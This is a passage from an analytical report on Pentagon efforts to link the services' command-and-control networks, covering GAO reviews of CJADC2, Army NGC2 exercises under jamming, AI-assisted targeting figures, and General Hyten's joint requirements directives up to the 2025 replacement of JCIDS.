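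A month earlier, her colleague Margaret Palmieri had described it more specifically, as largely existing systems connected to share data in new ways. She said the 2023 work had focused on long-range attacks on ships in the Indo-Pacific. In one experiment, the military sent digital targeting data from a regional headquarters to the unit that would fire. The next, in December 2023, added more weapons. Both used live data on working networks. But Breaking Defense's *First version of all-service battle network is ‘real and ready now’* also reported that commanders apparently could not yet use the system because Congress had not passed a budget.

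This was a real but narrow advance on 2023. It suggests that the Pentagon could make quick progress when it chose one mission and connected the systems for it, much as Cropsey wanted. Nobody has published evidence that it would work under attack.

GAO published a second, broader review in April 2025. Its auditors worked for more than two years, read classified plans and interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands. The Pentagon had asked for more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal 2025, but it had no framework to guide the spending or measure progress. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2.

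The Pentagon had made some progress by October 2024, when it listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform. One was to pass mission-type orders to subordinate commanders, which was Hyten's answer to disconnection. GAO recommended a framework for investment, a way to share lessons, and a plan to deal with the main obstacles. In July 2026 it still listed all three recommendations as open.

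The same review contains some of the few publicly available figures on AI-assisted targeting. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, reported that data-sharing and processing tools from one of the experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. A targeting team from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and officials believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000.

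These figures support Hyten's claim about speed, but they come from the users themselves and measure the number of targets, not how many were correct. The 5,000 figure was a hope and would mean one target every 17 seconds, day and night. At that pace, human control would depend heavily on how many people checked the targets and how much time each had.

Systems that work across the services have also had trouble moving past trials. The Washington Times (2026) reported a later GAO finding that one system for coordinating attacks across the services had made little progress after prototyping with US Indo-Pacific Command.

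### The Army's tests under attack

The best public evidence on whether a connected force can fight through attacks on its network comes from the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a set of radios, computers, shared data and applications. NGC2 tests Hyten's answer about disconnection, but as one service's system, it cannot show whether all the services can share data with one another.

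In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used a prototype in a Colorado exercise called Ivy Mass. The opposing side had 11 cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers, and it disrupted the equipment instead of having umpires announce that a radio had failed. But domestic rules forced the Army to use substitutes for real GPS jamming.

The opposing force did best when it jammed the network only partly. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces*, written by a reporter with the jamming team, describes how soldiers mistook the interference for a fault and spent their time troubleshooting. They did not turn on the sensors that would have detected the jamming. This complicates Hyten's sequence, because a unit has to realize it has lost the network before it starts to fight without it. The Army is developing algorithms to recognize the signs.

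The exercise also supported part of Hyten's case. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said the new system let his headquarters spread out and command "from anywhere". But he sounded closer to Dougherty when he said of jamming, "We're not going to tech our way out of this problem."

Practice against jamming made a visible difference. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes a device that engineers fitted to vehicles' communications cables to imitate jamming. Reports of soldiers overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. Some of that increase must come from there being much more interference to overcome, and Feeney does not say how often soldiers failed.

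The larger test came in July at Fort Irwin, California, where about 10,000 soldiers tested more than 90 technologies over ten days. A team of more than 100 people simulated additional friendly and enemy forces, whose messages raised network traffic to the level of a larger war. More than 100 assessors recorded the results. But *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that the simulation team was still working on a fuller model of jamming and other non-physical attacks, which it hoped to have ready for the next experiment. The simulation was therefore a better test of how much traffic the network could carry than of how it would perform under attack.

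In Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026), Ellis said that what "really worked" was the shared picture of where his soldiers and the enemy were, which helped the division fire and move faster. In DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), soldiers said that some of the AI applications were useful, but they also described fairly frequent connection problems, applications that lacked some necessary data, and equipment that overheated. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

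The Army declared NGC2 ready to expand to other units and said the system had shortened the time from finding a target to attacking it. But the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) gives no measurements, and it quotes Ellis describing the system as "functional but not optimized". Outsiders can conclude that the network was useful in harsh conditions, but without published rates of lost messages or mistaken targets, they cannot tell how much damage it would survive.

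The Army also had trouble with common standards internally. Its two test divisions had been using different versions of NGC2, one led by the defense company Anduril and the other by Lockheed Martin. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer, and Williams (2026), in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*, reported the plan to bring the divisions together. One data layer should reduce the number of interfaces but increase dependence on one supplier, a risk that officials had raised with GAO the year before.

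The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), published in August, reported that the Army had identified about $3.3 billion in costs through fiscal 2026, but found no detailed fielding schedule or lifetime cost estimate. In October, the commander responsible for fielding NGC2 said the timetable would depend on funding (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

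## Setting joint requirements for the services

The JROC usually saw a new weapon only after a service had decided what to build. Hyten wanted the JROC to state what every service's systems had to be able to do before the services designed them.

### How requirements reached the council

GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021) describes the JCIDS process as it worked in Hyten's time:

1. A service wrote a document that described a gap in what American forces could do and listed possible ways to fill it.
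2. It wrote a second document that proposed a specific system, with performance targets that testers could measure.
3. A Joint Staff official called the gatekeeper sent each document to the council, to a board below it, or back to the service for approval.
4. If the document stayed in the joint process, other Pentagon offices commented on it and the service tried to satisfy them.
5. The council or the board validated the document, which meant that it formally accepted the requirement.

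Congress had already reduced the council's role in this because it thought approvals took too long. Until November 2018, the council reviewed every program that would cost more than about $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy. After that, it reviewed only documents that contained joint performance requirements, such as a need to share information on joint networks, regardless of the program's cost. Each service proposed which of its requirements were joint, but the gatekeeper could overrule it.

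In September 2020, Hyten objected that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC) validated "a service concept", when "what was intended is the JROC would develop joint requirements" and tell the services to meet them. The quotations come from *Hyten to issue new joint requirements on handling data* (2020), a Defense News story reposted by sdquebec.ca.

Suppose the Navy wants a new anti-ship missile. Under the older process, it might choose a design and write the requirement around it. If the council then asked for a missile that could use targeting data from an Army radar, the Navy would have to redesign it or argue for an exception. Under Hyten's model, the Navy would still choose the engine, the warhead and the builder, but it would know before it started that the missile had to accept targeting data from other services.

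Hyten based his authority for this on the council's legal duty to identify new joint capabilities. "The law is one of my orders," he said at Brookings. But the duty to identify capabilities does not clearly include the power to impose them. The council's power to approve joint performance requirements was a firmer basis.

In January 2020 Hyten had called the council "an industrial-age model, not an information-age model". Kathleen Hicks, interviewing him for CSIS, asked whether he wanted to blow it up. He said he was still gathering information, but that the slowness was mostly "our own fault" and not Congress's. The Pentagon trained its staff to follow one approved route through the process, which was almost always slow. If he was right, a new council would soon have been as slow as the old one unless people's habits changed too.

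### The strategic directives

The new requirements were four strategic directives, one for each functional battle. Hyten said they would be "mandatory compliant" for all the services. His spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Hyten and the vice chiefs had spent over a year designing them.

All four contained requirements for data. The main one was that every weapon system's data had to be accessible. Breaking Defense took this to mean that future weapons would have to use open data standards, so that a contractor could not lock the Pentagon out. It cited the F-22 and F-35 fighters, which have incompatible radios even though Lockheed Martin made both. But Hyten said "every weapon system we have", which includes existing weapons.

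Old systems are hard to convert. Lieutenant General Daniel Karbler, who led the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said this of the Army's network to link its air-defense radars and launchers. Many of the older systems ran on proprietary software and were "very hard" to open up. A rule for new weapons alone would have been easier to follow, but it would have left much of the force incompatible for years.

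Requiring open software did not ensure that even new weapons would work together. Major General Dawn Dunlop, the Air Force's director of operational capabilities, said the Pentagon used to give "a big green checkmark" to any system with an open architecture, a design that lets other makers' products plug in. But there were several open architectures, and two open systems could still be incompatible. The council therefore planned to choose a handful of architectures and let each service adapt them, according to Breaking Defense's *It's Open Architectures For ALL New Weapons As JROC Sets JADC2 Requirements*.

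Hicks, by then deputy secretary of defense, also supported the data rule. On 5 May 2021 she issued a memo with a set of "data decrees" that required the Pentagon's data to be "visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable, and secure". The council aligned its own data requirements with hers. Her backing was important because the deputy secretary, unlike the council, can give orders to the whole department and has authority over its budget.

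Hyten wanted the data requirements to reach the services around the end of 2020, shortly after the JWC. Early in 2021, DoD planned to release the information advantage directive that spring, according to Federal News Network's *DoD will release document highlighting military needs in 5G, software and data*. In May, Hyten expected all four directives by the end of the month. He signed them in late June, and the council published them on 1 July. Rewriting the JWC after the October wargame probably caused part of the delay.

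In August 2021 Hyten announced plans for a fifth directive, on air and missile defense. Each service had looked for gaps in its own defenses as best it could, he said, but the council had never given them an overall structure "to plug into". Roque (2021) reports that the council planned to finish an assessment of the gaps by mid-December, about a month after Hyten was due to retire. The Pentagon had no good model of how defenses, attacks, and space and cyber operations fitted together across a whole campaign, and the council had only just approved a requirement for one. Without such a model, the council could write a general directive but would struggle to prove that a particular program was the wrong choice.

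### Hyten's threat to withhold money

Hyten warned that if programs missed the joint requirements, "you don't get through the gate, you don't get money," but he could not withhold the money himself.

The Pentagon has one process for setting requirements, another for managing programs and a third for allocating money, and the council ran only the first. The services propose their own budgets, the deputy secretary decides what goes into the department's request, and Congress provides the money. The council could make a program hard to defend by refusing to validate its requirement, but it needed the deputy secretary or Congress to cut off the program's funds.

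Some programs could also avoid joint review. The services could approve some themselves, and systems mature enough to be prototyped rapidly or fielded within five years could take a faster route called middle-tier acquisition, which was generally exempt from JCIDS. GAO found that an Army program had left JCIDS for this route, yet the Joint Staff's database still listed it as validated after a review of about 800 days.

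The database also showed no Navy approvals between 2018 and October 2020, although the Navy said it had three. Opening an approved document could replace its approval date with the current date. Because the staff could not reliably count the programs it had approved, it would have had trouble checking which ones complied with four new directives.

The council's membership was a further weakness, because Hyten was asking the vice chiefs to police their own services. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) quotes Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary from 2021 to early 2025, as saying of the council and its process, "They never met a military service requirement they didn't like." Kendall may also have been thinking of the period before the directives, since he had been the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer years earlier, but he was in a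 good position to notice if the directives had made the council stricter. No program is publicly known to have lost its funding for failing to meet a directive.

Senator John McCain once demanded to know whom Hyten would fire over a failing program, and Hyten replied that a Pentagon committee was responsible. "You don't hold committees accountable for anything," he told the CSIS audience.

### The services' response

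The services resisted Hyten's plan at first. In July 2021 he said that for the first six months they "were kind of fighting that process", Breaking Defense reported. At Brookings that September, he called their resistance "a little bit of reticence". The Navy had been slower to take part than the Army and the Air Force. Dunlop said in late 2020 that the Navy was in talks with the Joint Staff and would become more involved.

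Hyten said the services changed their minds when they saw that clear requirements at the outset would help them plan budgets and buy weapons faster. This is plausible because late design changes are expensive, but it is Hyten's account of what other people thought, and he gave it within three months of publishing the directives. The services had agreed to general requirements, which would be harder to accept when one of them had to redesign or give up a program it wanted.

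GAO published its review in October 2021, a month before Hyten retired. It examined JCIDS, not the directives, but it bears on his claim that central requirements would save time. Joint Staff guidance allowed 103 days to review a document that proposed a specific system. GAO found no analysis behind that figure, and all 12 documents it examined took longer. The average review time can't be determined from so small a sample, which also included a document for the withdrawn Army program.

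The council was not responsible for all of the delay. The guidance allowed 30 days to resolve comments from other offices, but most of the services' documents took longer. The Air Force and the Navy also held internal reviews during the joint review, whereas the Army held its internal review beforehand. Officials from the services told GAO that the comments did not hinder them and had improved the documents.

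Hyten's approach could have prevented delays caused by late arguments over whether systems would work together. It would have done less to reduce delays from disputes over cost or testing, or from the services' internal reviews. The same evidence also weakens the case for abolishing joint review, because some of the delay led to better requirements and the services themselves caused some of it.

### The end of JCIDS

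On 20 August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to close JCIDS. The official text, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated 7 November and directs the council, as far as the law permits, to stop validating individual services' requirements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* described this as returning authority over requirements to the services after 22 years, though they had regained much of it in 2018.

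Under the order's interim rules, a document counts as a joint performance requirement only if the Vice Chairman signs a memo that cites the legal basis and explains why it is necessary. The Joint Staff then has 15 days to decide, with a single round of comments. All other documents go back to the service. The order breaks most clearly with Hyten's model by making joint rules the exception, when he had wanted them to apply to every weapon.

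Other parts of the order are closer to what Hyten wanted. The council must now rank the joint force's most important operational problems every year, drawing on the JWC among other required documents. He had complained that the council neglected this kind of ranking. A new board, co-led by the Vice Chairman and the deputy secretary, recommends how to spend a reserve that budget officials set aside for these problems, beginning with the fiscal 2027 budget. In exceptional cases the board can also single out a service's program for changes or cancellation.

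The board therefore has the influence over funding that Hyten's council lacked. It can pay a service to solve a joint problem, and the official with authority over the budget co-leads it. But it works on only a few problems at a time, which suits a project such as linking the missiles and sensors needed to attack ships in the Pacific much better than it suits a common data standard. A standard has to cover thousands of ordinary systems that will never appear on a list of top problems. For those systems, the order requires the services to make technical interoperability one aim of their own reforms.

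Most of the former officials and experts whom Breaking Defense quoted welcomed the change. Eric Felt, a former Air Force space acquisition official, said that the most successful recent programs had all been exempt from JCIDS. This is some evidence against JCIDS, though the exempt programs may have succeeded because senior leaders already favored them. A senior service official, who spoke anonymously, was less sure about the change and asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" The official said that the council had let the joint force see what each service was building, and that without it the Army might buy small drones of little use across the distances of the Pacific.

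Congress was considering its own changes as part of the 2026 defense authorization act. The House Armed Services Committee proposed that the council stop validating "highly specific capability documents". It would instead study threats and write statements of joint requirements, a new directorate would compare ways to meet them, and the deputy secretary would decide. This kept Hyten's sequence, in which the joint need came before the system. The Senate committee's version would have ended the council's power to approve requirements, so Hyten's directives could not have been mandatory. The council would have advised on threats, gaps and technology, while officials in the services managed requirements for groups of similar weapons.

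House officials hoped to cut the time needed to settle a requirement from 800 days to about five months. The 800-day figure may be unreliable because GAO had found problems with the Joint Staff's records.

The Pentagon had put a detailed replacement for JCIDS into effect by the end of January 2026. According to Bertuca's *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (2026), the new process gave the services more authority and tied requirements more closely to funding.

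The replacement has not settled the old argument over who looks after joint needs. Tran and two colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, wrote in *Accelerating the Fielding of Capabilities for Combatant Commands* (2026) that combatant commanders still depended on other people's processes, which often produced solutions built around one service, with joint integration "as an afterthought". They proposed putting a combatant commander in charge of each funded joint problem, with the power to change priorities and direct funds toward integration. This would also be central direction, but it would come from the commander who has to fight with the equipment rather than, as in Hyten's approach, from a council of vice chiefs.

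Greater authority for the services has also not yet produced the speed that the reformers promised. In December 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* put the average time to deliver a new weapon at 12 years. The services were rewriting their requirements rules, but their plans fell short of leading companies' practices, partly because the services hesitated to let the managers of related programs make trade-offs among those programs.
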